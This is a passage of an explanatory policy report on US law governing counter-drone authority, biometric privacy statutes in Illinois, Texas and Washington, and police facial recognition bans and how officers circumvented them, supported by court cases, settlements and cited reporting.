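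The Illinois Attorney General can investigate an agency that seems to violate the act repeatedly. If the office uses this power, it provides a check that a reporting duty alone does not.

Bentley argues that broad limits also block harmless and useful flights, and asks legislatures to write narrower ones. The early bills are open to this criticism, since their sponsors had to guess which uses would become common. But once a long list of exceptions covers most flights, the warrant rule protects people mainly in the investigations that police themselves decide are outside the list.

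### Congress gives police authority to stop drones

States could ban a flight over a prison, but until recently their officers could do little about a drone already in the air. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft. An officer who jammed a drone or shot it down risked breaking federal laws on aircraft destruction, computer fraud and wiretapping. Only four federal departments had clear permission to stop drones in these ways, though local officers could take part if the FBI deputized them.

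In September 2025, more than 30 governors asked Congress to change this, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress responded with the SAFER SKIES Act, which the president signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. The act allows trained state and local police and prison officers to detect drones that pose a credible threat and, with further certification, to disable them.

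Congress kept a good deal of control. HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026) describes the rule that put the act into effect on July 1, 2026. An agency must adopt a written policy on privacy and safety and register through an FBI portal. An officer can qualify to detect drones with about an hour of online training, but must take a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama to disable them. Agencies may use only approved equipment and must report each takedown to air traffic control within five minutes and to the federal government within 48 hours. Knowingly acting without required federal coordination can bring a fine of up to $100,000. The authority expires in December 2031 unless Congress renews it.

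In the same act, Congress expanded what state officers may do and preempted state law where it might hinder a certified officer.

Jamming raises a separate problem because a federal communications statute bans deliberate interference with licensed radio signals. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave qualifying agencies permission for 180 days and ruled that they could share the federal government's immunity from that ban. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, asked the commission to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that Congress left the ban in place and that the new rule treats local police as acting independently. If they act independently, they cannot share an immunity meant for the federal government's agents.

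CTIA's members have a commercial interest in keeping jammers off their frequencies, but their legal point is serious because the new program exists to let police act without becoming federal deputies.

#### What states did in 2026

State legislatures acted before the federal rule was ready. By June, 38 states had introduced drone bills in 2026 and 23 had enacted laws (Klein and Williams 2026, *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy*). The World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary gave them a deadline. Eleven states and the District of Columbia received a total of $250 million in federal money to defend those events against drones.

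Indiana's law, the most cautious, takes effect only once federal law authorizes state or local action, and it limits police to federally approved methods. The version of the Alabama Legislature's *HB274* that passed its first chamber would have let prison officers jam drones only as far as federal law allowed, but it attached no such condition to "hacking" or physically capturing them.

South Dakota went further with *House Bill 1280* (2026), which makes it a felony to fly a drone over a prison, jail or military facility without permission and lets police use countermeasures approved by a state department. The bill does not mention federal certification. An officer who relied on it alone would still risk breaking federal law, because a state cannot waive federal law. The flight ban is also more open to legal challenge than the one in Texas because it has no altitude limit and no exemption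 for commercial pilots.

Tennessee passed one law that regulates what drones are used for and another that regulates where they can fly. The first bars surveillance flights over schools without an administrator's permission, and the second keeps drones at least 400 feet away from ticketed events. The school law would be easier to defend against a preemption claim because it is limited to surveillance, but the event law may also survive if a court considers the restricted areas small enough. Tennessee and New Hampshire also restricted their own agencies from buying certain foreign drones, but these restrictions don't apply to private pilots.

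At the US Open tennis tournament in August 2026, the New York Police Department prepared to stop drones under its own authority. Its commissioner said no state or local agency had done this before (Kost, 2026, *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*). The department had still worked with federal partners during the World Cup earlier that summer, when it seized nearly 100 drones (*NYPD Seizes Nearly 100 Drones During World Cup Security Push*, 2026).

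The main obstacle now is a lack of training. When the federal rule took effect, only about 46 agencies had officers who had completed the course on disabling drones, and the federal government expected about 150 to qualify within two years. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reported that 29 governors asked on October 6, 2026, for more places at the FBI's center, regional courses and a program for prison staff.

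## Why were similar face-data laws enforced so differently in Illinois, Texas and Washington?

Texas hardly used its drone law, and it did not use its face-data law for more than a decade. Then, in 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had scanned Texans' faces without consent. In Illinois, private individuals had been suing companies under a similar law since 2015. Washington's law dates from 2017 and has led to no well-known case.

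These laws protect biometric identifiers, which are measurements of the body that can identify a person. Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, converts its geometry into a set of numbers called a template, and looks for a match among stored templates. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. The three laws cover companies, while separate laws limit police use of the same software.

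### The three statutes side by side

The table compares Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the biometric chapter of Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* and Washington's *Biometric Identifiers* law (2017).

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2008 | April 2009 | 2017 |
| What it protects | Retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of hand or face geometry, and information based on them | The same list of identifiers | Data from automatic body measurements, but not photographs, recordings or "data generated therefrom" |
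| Duty before collection | Written notice of the purpose and period, and a written release | Notice and consent, in any form | Notice, consent, or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Sale of the data | Banned | Banned, with a few exceptions | Allowed with consent and in several other situations |
| Deletion | Once the purpose is met, or within three years of the last contact | Generally within a year after the purpose ends | When the company no longer reasonably needs the data |
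| Money at stake | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual losses if greater | Up to $25,000 per violation | Penalties under the state's consumer protection act |
| Who may sue | Any person "aggrieved" | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Illinois and Texas come close to a natural experiment. Their laws protect the same identifiers and require companies to ask before collecting them, but only Illinois lets the people who were scanned sue. The comparison is imperfect because the laws also differ in other ways. Illinois requires paperwork, and a plaintiff can easily prove that a company skipped it. Illinois damages also go to individuals, which gives them and their lawyers a reason to sue, while Texas penalties go to the state.

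Washington, like Texas, leaves enforcement to its attorney general, but its law covers too little to be a good test of that approach. Under the Illinois act, a photo service that sorts customers' uploaded pictures by face, a restaurant whose workers clock in by fingerprint, and a shop that scans visitors' faces to spot known thieves would all normally need written releases. In Washington, probably none of them needs consent. The photo service uses data generated from photographs, which the law excludes. The restaurant does not sell or disclose fingerprints for unrelated marketing, so it has no "commercial purpose" as the law defines it. The shop can rely on a security exemption. Even a diligent attorney general could therefore investigate all three and have no grounds to sue.

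### Seven quiet years in Illinois

Illinois legislators were worried about people paying for groceries with a fingerprint. A draft of the bill mentioned "Pay By Touch", a payment service that companies were testing at banks, grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The company behind it went bankrupt at about that time, and its customers wondered who would get their fingerprints. In the final act, legislators found that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known" and that most people were "weary" (presumably wary) of biometrics. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025) by the ACLU of Illinois, which led the campaign for it.

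Illinois legislators could have regulated only fingerprint payments, but they listed several body measurements in the act, including face geometry, when few consumers had encountered facial recognition. The act was therefore broad enough to apply when Facebook began suggesting names for the people in users' photos a few years later.

Hardly anyone used the Illinois act before 2015. Not all companies were complying, since the class action against Facebook covered face templates from as early as 2011. Probably few people knew that the act existed or that software was measuring their faces. A private right of action lets people sue, but somebody has to notice the violation first. Once lawyers noticed violations, the number of cases grew quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) noted that the Illinois act had already led to numerous class actions.

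### Lawsuits without a proven injury

Companies replied that the people suing them had lost nothing. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Six Flags had taken a thumbprint from Stacy Rosenbach's son for his theme park season pass without the written notice and release that the act requires. Rosenbach did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. A lower court had distinguished such "technical" violations from actual ones, but the justices reversed it. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Supreme Court Decides Actual Harm Not Required to Bring Claim* reports that they held unanimously that a person need not allege "some actual injury or adverse effect" to sue.

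Unlike the farmers who sued cloud seeders, an Illinois plaintiff after *Rosenbach* had to prove only that a company had taken a fingerprint or face scan without following the rules. According to Balch & Bingham's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Actual Harm Unnecessary for Standing* (2019), the ruling could affect hundreds of pending cases. One was the Facebook case, which had moved to a federal court in California. Within a week of the ruling, the plaintiffs filed *Patel v. Facebook Motion to Vacate* (2019), which cited *Rosenbach* against Facebook's reading of the act.

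In January 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, and it raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first sum was enough. Well over a million Illinois users received nearly $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied photos of people from public websites and used them to build a search engine for faces. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Private companies were among its early customers. After The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, people sued Clearview in several states.

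A separate suit that the ACLU brought in Illinois state court changed Clearview's business more than any other case, removing the company from most of the private market under a single state's privacy law. Under a May 2022 settlement, a permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview has served only government agencies and their contractors since then, if not earlier.

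The class action seeking money from Clearview has gone much worse. The company could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated for the cash value of a 23 percent stake, payable if the company went public or was sold. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the settlement, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did.

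On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, threw out the approval of that settlement in *In re Clearview AI* because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. The judges did not object in principle to paying Illinois residents more. They noted that the claims from the other three states were "novel and untested", since none of the laws behind them was written for biometric data.

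### How a count of scans produced $17 billion

The act allows damages "for each violation", but did not originally define a violation. Latrina Cothron worked for the hamburger chain White Castle, where employees scanned a finger to use the company's computers. She argued that every scan broke the law. Shortly before deciding her case, the Illinois Supreme Court had given plaintiffs five years to sue (Stiehl and Dirk, 2023, *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve For Defendants*), so a claim could cover a great many scans.

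In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with the plaintiff, by four votes to three, that each scan of a worker's fingerprint gave rise to a separate claim. The dissenters thought a worker loses control of a fingerprint only once, at the first scan. White Castle warned of "annihilative liability" of more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 current and former workers, according to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 1,800 scans at $1,000 each.

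The table compares the two ways of counting for one worker who scans a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts, making 500 scans. It assumes that the employer never obtained a written release and was negligent, except in the second row.

| Case | Damages per scan | Damages per person |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, 250 shifts | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| The same worker, if the employer was reckless | $2.5 million | $5,000 |
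| 200 such workers, 250 shifts each | $100 million | $200,000 |
| 200 such workers, 1,250 shifts each | $500 million | $200,000 |

The per-scan totals bear no relation to any plausible harm. But per-person counting also has a weakness, as the last two rows show. Once an employer has unlawfully scanned its existing staff, scanning them for four more years adds nothing to the damages.

Judges could still award less than the theoretical maximum, because the majority in *Cothron* treated damages as discretionary. It also asked the legislature to "make clear its intent", as Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023) reports. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, a tiny fraction of the maximum. In the first case under the Illinois law to reach a jury, truck drivers won $228 million from the railroad BNSF over fingerprint scans. The judge vacated the award,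 and the parties settled in 2024, according to the legal information site Recording Law. Still, a company that could in theory lose billions has a strong reason to settle, even if it has a good defense.

### The 2024 amendment

The legislature amended the law, as the court had invited it to do. Since August 2, 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method owes "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment kept the right to sue and the companies' duties. It also made compliance easier by allowing people to sign a release electronically.

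Legislators did not say whether the amendment applied to cases already in court. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, claimed that the railroad Union Pacific had unlawfully scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could seek $7.5 million. Under the amendment, he could seek only $5,000 in total. Three federal trial judges, in his case and two others, held that the amendment did not apply to earlier conduct. One of them had first ruled that it did, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*.

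On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit reversed all three. Illinois courts apply a change in procedure or remedies to pending cases, but not a change in people's rights and duties. The court treated the amendment as a change in remedies because the legislature had changed the section on damages and left alone the section that tells companies what to do, Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. It read *Cothron* as deciding when a person can sue, not how many awards that person can collect. The plaintiffs argued that a law that wipes out millions of dollars in liability does more than adjust a remedy. Several state courts had refused to apply the amendment to earlier conduct, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

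Illinois state courts do not have to follow the federal ruling. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), who defend employers, point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that smaller claims may now fall below the minimum amounts that federal courts require. This could send some cases to state courts, where a judge may disagree with the ruling. Duffy and colleagues also warn that the cap does not expressly cover failures to publish a deletion policy or protect the data, and that a company may owe more than one award if it uses two collection methods or shares data with two recipients.

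A large class can still claim billions of dollars. Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion over face scans in its Photos app, and in summer 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to hear its appeal against class certification (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That sum equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, so it does not depend on the number of scans. In October, a trial judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).

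Federal law has interfered less with these cases than with the drone laws. Congress has passed no general law on companies' use of biometric data, so the Illinois act has little to conflict with. The main exception is federal labor law, which preempts claims by many unionized workers and sends their disputes to arbitration.

### What changed in Texas

Recording Law's *Texas Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the Texas law as "largely dormant" for over a decade. Attorney General Ken Paxton then sued Meta in February 2022 over Facebook's photo tagging, and Google that October over products including Google Photos. Meta agreed in July 2024 to settle for $1.4 billion, paid over five years. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025, but that deal also settled Texas's claims about location tracking and private browsing, so only part of the money relates to biometric data.

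Texas's law had not become much stronger before 2022, as the state already had the $25,000 penalty and the power to sue. The changes were mostly outside the statute. Private plaintiffs in Illinois had spent years establishing how Facebook's system worked, and their $650 million settlement showed that such a claim could be worth a lot of money. Suing large technology companies had also become popular with politicians in both parties. Texas hired private law firms to help with the Meta case, which eased the staff shortage that often limits attorneys general.

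Facebook is the closest comparison between Illinois and Texas because it offered the same feature in both states. Illinois users sued in 2015, and the state of Texas sued seven years later. By then, Facebook had announced that it would shut down the feature worldwide and delete more than a billion face templates, so Texas could seek penalties for what Facebook had done but was too late to stop it.

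Facebook, now Meta, settled for about $50 per resident in Illinois and about $45 per resident in Texas. Recording Law describes the Texas settlements as dwarfing anything in Illinois, but Texas has many more people. The Texas money went to the state, while Illinois users received checks.

The Texas Legislature has since narrowed the law. From January 2026, it no longer covers using biometric identifiers to develop or train AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific person. It also exempts AI systems that prevent fraud or other illegal activity, which may include systems that shops use to look for thieves.

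### What companies did in response

Several companies withdrew products from one or both states:

- Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes its owners' faces, in Illinois.
- In 2018, Google released a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but left out Illinois and Texas.
- In May 2022, three months after Texas sued, Meta switched off some filters and avatars for users in both states. It said that the effects did not use facial recognition and that it wanted to avoid lawsuits.

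Google's decision is the most informative, because Texas had not yet sued anyone under its law. The law still seems to have been enough to keep a novelty that earned Google little out of the state, but it did not make Facebook give up photo tagging, which was more useful to the company. Meta's decision suggests that the laws also discouraged uses they may not have covered. Some of the people who lost a harmless filter would surely have agreed to a scan if asked.

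Facebook's reasons for shutting down its face recognition worldwide in 2021 are harder to determine. The company cited public concern and unclear rules. The Illinois settlement was probably one reason, but federal regulators had also imposed a new privacy order on the company in 2019.

Companies can also reduce their legal risk by leaving biometric data on the user's phone. The Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023) summarizes an earlier decision in Apple's favor over its optional face and fingerprint recognition. The court held that Apple did not possess the data because it stayed on customers' devices, outside the company's control. Samsung won a similar case because users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Storing the data this way also protects privacy, since a thief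 cannot steal millions of templates from one server. The Photos case suggests that the defense will not always succeed before trial.

### Were the private lawsuits worth it?

Business groups have attacked the Illinois act for years. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023) complained of "astronomical" damages for "no-injury" violations, and the Institute for Legal Reform (2026), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that Illinois encourages unwarranted lawsuits. Both groups speak for likely defendants, but the record partly supports them. Many suits concerned employees who knew they were scanning a finger to clock in and whose employer had failed to complete a form. Lawyers had good reason to prefer these cases, since it was easy to prove the form was missing and every shift added to the claim. The Clearview settlement, which all the original class representatives declined to support,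 also suggests that class lawyers and their clients don't always want the same thing.

The argument that nobody was hurt is weaker, because victims of a stolen fingerprint database may not find out for years and may never be able to trace a fraud to the company that lost the data. A law that made them prove a loss first would seldom be enforced. Still, there is no good evidence that Texans suffered more theft or misuse of biometric data than Illinois residents did while the Texas law went unused.

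Defenders of private suits can point to Texas, where only the state can sue. It brought no case for nearly 13 years, although Facebook was tagging photos there for much of that time. It then sued two of the world's largest companies, and ordinary employers had little to fear. In Illinois, private plaintiffs sued railroads, restaurants and a theme park, as well as the start-up that built a search engine for faces.

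On balance, the worst results in Illinois came from how courts counted violations, which the legislature changed in a 2024 amendment without taking away the right to sue. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the Seventh Circuit's ruling to lower settlements. Lawyers may no longer take a $1,000 claim against a small employer.

Washington has since adopted a system between the two. Its My Health My Data Act of 2023 treats biometric data as health data and lets individuals sue, according to EdLaw's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)*. They must sue under the state's consumer protection act, which requires them to prove injury to their business or property and does not provide an automatic $1,000 in damages.

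## Why were limits on police facial recognition reversed or bypassed?

The biometric privacy laws of Illinois, Texas and Washington restrict companies but not police searches. In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. States followed with bans, moratoria and detailed rules. By late 2024, 13 states restricted police use in some way, according to *Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), by the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies.

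Several of these limits were short-lived or easy to avoid. California let a moratorium expire after three years. Within a year of a ban taking effect, Virginia's legislature voted to replace it. In San Francisco, officers got around the ban by asking other agencies to run searches for them.

### How a face search leads to an arrest

Departments differ in the details, but a search usually goes like this:

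1. An officer obtains a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. This is the probe image.
2. Software turns the face into a template and compares it with those of stored photographs, such as a state's mugshots or the billions of web pictures collected by Clearview AI.
3. It returns a list of candidates whose faces are similar.
4. An examiner studies the list and may give an investigator one name as a lead. Some departments have a second examiner check the choice.
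5. The investigator looks for other evidence, such as a witness or phone records, before seeking an arrest.

Known wrongful arrests have mostly happened because police skipped the last step, corroborating the match. Detroit police jailed Robert Williams over a theft from a store he had not entered since 2014, although he had an alibi. The search result carried a warning in capital letters that it was not probable cause for an arrest. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest based on a face match. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), a staff analysis of a bill, cites a New York Times count of five such arrests by March 2023. All five men were Black, and police seem to have done little investigating beyond the face match. The real number is probably higher, because officers often treat a match like a confidential tip and leave it out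 of their reports.

The software also makes more mistakes with some faces than with others. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs in 2019, they wrongly identified people of color up to 100 times as often as white men, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those tests used clear pictures, while police often have blurry or distant ones. In body camera tests for a 2020 Purdue University dissertation, error rates were as high as 100 percent when the wearer was moving.

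Programs have improved since then, but accuracy solves only part of the problem. If the culprit's picture isn't in the database, everyone on the candidate list is innocent, and a better program may find a more convincing lookalike.

### Seven laws and what became of them

| Law | What it restricts | End date |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Bans use by police and other city agencies | None |
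| California, 2019 | Banned facial recognition on police body cameras and their footage | Expired January 1, 2023 |
| Washington, 2020 | Allows use, but requires public reports, human review and, for most live tracking, a warrant | None |
| Vermont, 2020 | Bans police use until the legislature authorizes it; a 2021 exception covers child sexual exploitation cases | None |
| Maine, 2021 | Bans most government use, but police investigating a serious crime may ask certain other agencies for a search | None |
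| Virginia, 2021 | Bans local and campus police from buying or using the technology unless a statute expressly allows it | Replaced in 2022; back since July 2026, at least for campus police |
| Virginia, 2022 | Allowed police to use it for 14 purposes under detailed rules | Expired July 1, 2026 |

None of the four laws without an end date is known to have been repealed. They range from an almost complete ban in San Francisco to a regulatory system in Washington, so strictness alone doesn't explain which laws lasted, and whether a law had an end date mattered more.

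### How California's moratorium lapsed

Cities bought body cameras to hold police officers accountable. California legislators feared that facial recognition would turn the cameras into a way to identify everyone an officer passed, and in October 2019 they banned police from using it with body cameras for three years. Police could still search with pictures from other cameras, as Security Today's *California Becomes Third State to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2019) noted. BuzzFeed News found in 2021 that 140 state and local agencies in California had used or tried the facial recognition tool Clearview.

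In 2022 a bill to extend the moratorium indefinitely failed in the state senate. Staff of the senate's public safety committee had found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police. That finding is limited evidence, because the ban may have changed little for police. Axon, the leading maker of body cameras, had itself decided against using facial recognition in its products.

Legislators considered two rival bills in 2023, but neither became law. One would have restored the moratorium for ten years, which a committee cut to three. More than 50 civil rights and social justice organizations supported it, and more than 20 law enforcement organizations opposed it. The other bill came from Phil Ting, the assembly member who had written the original moratorium. It would have let police use facial recognition on pictures from any camera if they had a written policy and did not treat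 a match as enough for an arrest.

California therefore ended up with neither the ban nor the rules. Once the moratorium expired, its supporters had to pass another bill to stop police from using the software on body camera footage, and police organizations only had to block that bill. California's cloning committee had foreseen this problem in 2002, when it advised the state to ban reproductive cloning with no end date.

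### Virginia's ban, its replacement and its return

Virginia's 2021 ban covered local and campus police, and any department already using facial recognition had to stop after July 1 of that year (Virginia Public Access Project, 2021). The ban did not cover the State Police. Legislators voted to replace it in March 2022, and the new law was enacted on April 27.

Most members of both parties in each chamber supported reversing Virginia's ban, as did every senator in the Virginia Legislative Black Caucus, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The association argued that the state had rushed into the ban. Its members stood to gain from the reversal, but judging by the votes, support went well beyond the industry.

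The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* sets out the rules for the State Police, which closely match those for other departments. Officers could search for a suspect if they had reasonable suspicion, and could also try to identify victims, missing people and the dead. They could not track people in public in real time. An operator who ran an unauthorized search committed a misdemeanor, and a second violation meant dismissal.

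Virginia's law also barred police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. Alabama's law of the same year is looser and only bars them from relying on a match alone. Virginia's version forces investigators to find other evidence, which might have prevented an arrest like Williams's. But it also means a judge may approve a warrant without learning that the investigation started with a face match.

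#### What the accuracy test measured

Claims of better accuracy helped win support for the new law. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the software would have to be at least 98 percent accurate "across all demographic groups". The enacted standard was somewhat weaker, requiring a program to have 98 percent "true positives" on at least one relevant NIST dataset and "minimal" differences in performance between groups.

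A true positive rate measures how often a program finds the right person when that person's picture is in the database. A program could therefore pass the 98 percent test and still regularly suggest innocent people when the culprit's picture is missing. The requirement about differences between groups might have excluded some bad programs, but the law did not define "minimal".

#### Almost nobody used the new power

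The 2022 law required police departments to publish yearly figures on their searches and ordered the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services to analyze them by November 2025, eight months before the law was due to expire. The agency's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) states that no police department had reported any searches in 2023 or 2024, so the agency had no data to analyze and made no recommendations.

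It surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why, and got 154 usable answers. Of these departments, 151 said they had not used facial recognition, and 132 of those had never considered it. About half of the 132 cited a lack of money, and 57 said the idea had never come up. Only eight complained about the state's policy or reporting requirements.

The other three departments had used facial recognition. Two had lawfully withheld their figures to protect investigations, and one did not know it had to report. The public reports therefore missed every department that the survey found had used the technology. The survey relied on departments to describe their own conduct and did not include sheriffs' offices, but it suggests that neither the ban nor the rules had much effect on most of Virginia's police, who had little money for facial recognition and little interest in it.

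The Virginia State Police owned a system but reported no searches from 2022 through 2025. They stopped using the system in March 2024 and had not replaced it, according to their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026). By contrast, police in Bristol, a city of fewer than 20,000 people, started using Clearview in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*).

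The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a briefing for police and prosecutors, listed the 2022 law as expiring on July 1, 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 ban applies to campus police again from that date. The ban on local police has presumably returned too, because the 2022 law had replaced both bans. If so, Bristol needs a new statute to keep its program.

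The 2021 ban never applied to the State Police, whose rules came from the 2022 act. When that act expired, they apparently lost its rules, including the ban on live tracking, and no ban replaced those rules. Because the legislature did not act, Virginia's small departments are under a ban, while its largest agency has more freedom than before.

### Learning or erosion?

Supporters of Virginia's 2022 law have a fair case that it improved on the ban. The ban had stopped local police from using facial recognition to identify an unknown corpse as well as to search for a protester. The new law distinguished between those uses, required training and records, and made misuse a crime. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans* (2022) presents Virginia as one of several places replacing blanket bans with safeguards.

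Critics thought the safeguards were too weak. The ACLU of Virginia objected that the bill extended facial recognition from the State Police to every local department, required no warrant, and gave those departments access to millions of pictures, including some from social media. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, warned that police could use the technology in any investigation with reasonable suspicion, however minor the crime. It predicted that people would be more reluctant to speak or protest, and that people of color would suffer most.

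The lack of searches leaves both sides without much evidence. Neither the feared surveillance by local police nor the promised benefits appeared. Legislators also could not have learned much from the ban, because they replaced it after less than ten months. They had changed their minds about the technology's risks before anyone could measure the harm done by banning it. The 2022 law included a better plan for gathering evidence, but it depended on police using the technology and reporting that use.

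California is a clearer case of erosion. Its legislature let the moratorium end without putting safeguards in its place, even though it had some evidence that the moratorium did little harm to policing. Legislative staff doubted that rules would work, because police had widely disregarded the state's existing limits on license plate readers.

Crime affected the debate most visibly in New Orleans. The city had banned facial recognition, although police had been using it for years. Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked for the ban to be reversed, and in 2022, while killings were rising, the council replaced it with rules for using the technology (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

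### Searches by other agencies

A city can ban its own officers from running facial recognition searches, but the county sheriff or the police in the next town may still have the software. The Markup asked officials in Massachusetts cities with bans whether they could use results from searches run by others (*Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans*, 2021). Easthampton police said they could accept a match from another police agency but not from a business. Northampton's police chief thought his department could accept matches from either. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said Northampton's law contained no such exceptions.

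San Francisco's police also had other agencies run searches for them. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that officers had used a search run elsewhere to help build a gun case. In 2024 The Washington Post reviewed police documents and counted at least five requests since the ban. A regional intelligence center ran some of the searches and police in neighboring Daly City ran others, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*. The Post found that none of them succeeded, which appears to conflict with the Chronicle's account.

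Police in Austin, Texas, which had also banned the technology, made at least 13 requests from 2020 on, and several led to arrests. Officers in both cities had apparently acted without formal approval from their departments, which both promised to investigate. San Francisco's police said the city had imposed no consequences, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

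The department later admitted to six violations and blamed most of them on two officers. In July 2024 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued, alleging that police had repeatedly broken the ban and failed to file required documents about their surveillance equipment (Biometric Update, *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*).

These numbers are small for cities of that size. Los Angeles police, who had no such ban, ran nearly 30,000 searches between 2009 and 2020. The bans in San Francisco and Austin may therefore have prevented a great deal of routine use, even though some officers evaded them. But other requests may have left no record, and police accounts can be incomplete. The Los Angeles police had repeatedly denied having records on facial recognition, and at times denied using it at all.

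Legislators can write a law that covers outsourced searches. California's moratorium expressly applied to requests to other agencies and private parties. Maine instead made such requests the lawful way for police to use facial recognition when investigating serious crimes, which gives police less reason to hide the requests.

### The private camera network in New Orleans

In New Orleans, police received face matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer. It has thousands of cameras around the city, and more than 200 of them can recognize faces. The software compared passersby with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers' phones through an app. This went on for about two years, although city policy prohibited automated facial recognition for surveillance (French, 2025).

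The live facial recognition network in New Orleans is more intrusive than the searches in San Francisco because it scans everyone who walks past, whereas a search for one suspect starts with a picture from a crime. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), New Orleans is the first American city known to have such a network.

Police paused the alerts in April 2025 only after questions from The Washington Post (Axios, *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network*, 2025). The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, concluded that the alerts probably violated the city's 2022 ordinance. She then asked the council to allow them, citing the January 2025 terrorist attack on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten inmates from the local jail that May. Project NOLA had helped track one of the escapees (Biometric Update, *New Orleans police seek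 expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*).

That example supports the case for live alerts, but a single capture is little evidence of how often the system was wrong. The council considered an ordinance to authorize the network, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025. Project NOLA had also cut police off from its cameras for a time. It restored their access after a meeting on November 4, but the live alerts stayed off (Biometric Update, *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*). No penalty against an officer or the nonprofit has come to light.

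Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by UW Tech Policy Lab, worries that surveillance by private groups lets police avoid legal protections that apply only to officials. A city can reduce that risk by regulating what its officers receive as well as what they operate, but it still needs a way to find out what they receive. In New Orleans and San Francisco, reporters uncovered most of this information.

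### Federal agents in states with limits

None of these laws binds federal officers. California's moratorium barred state and local police from using facial recognition with their body cameras but left federal agents free to use it. GAO reported in 2021 that 20 federal agencies used the technology and that ten planned to expand their use.

In 2025, immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks the faces of people they stop against government records. Illinois's biometric privacy law offers no protection against the app because it restricts only companies. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago challenged the app's use in a federal lawsuit over immigration enforcement.

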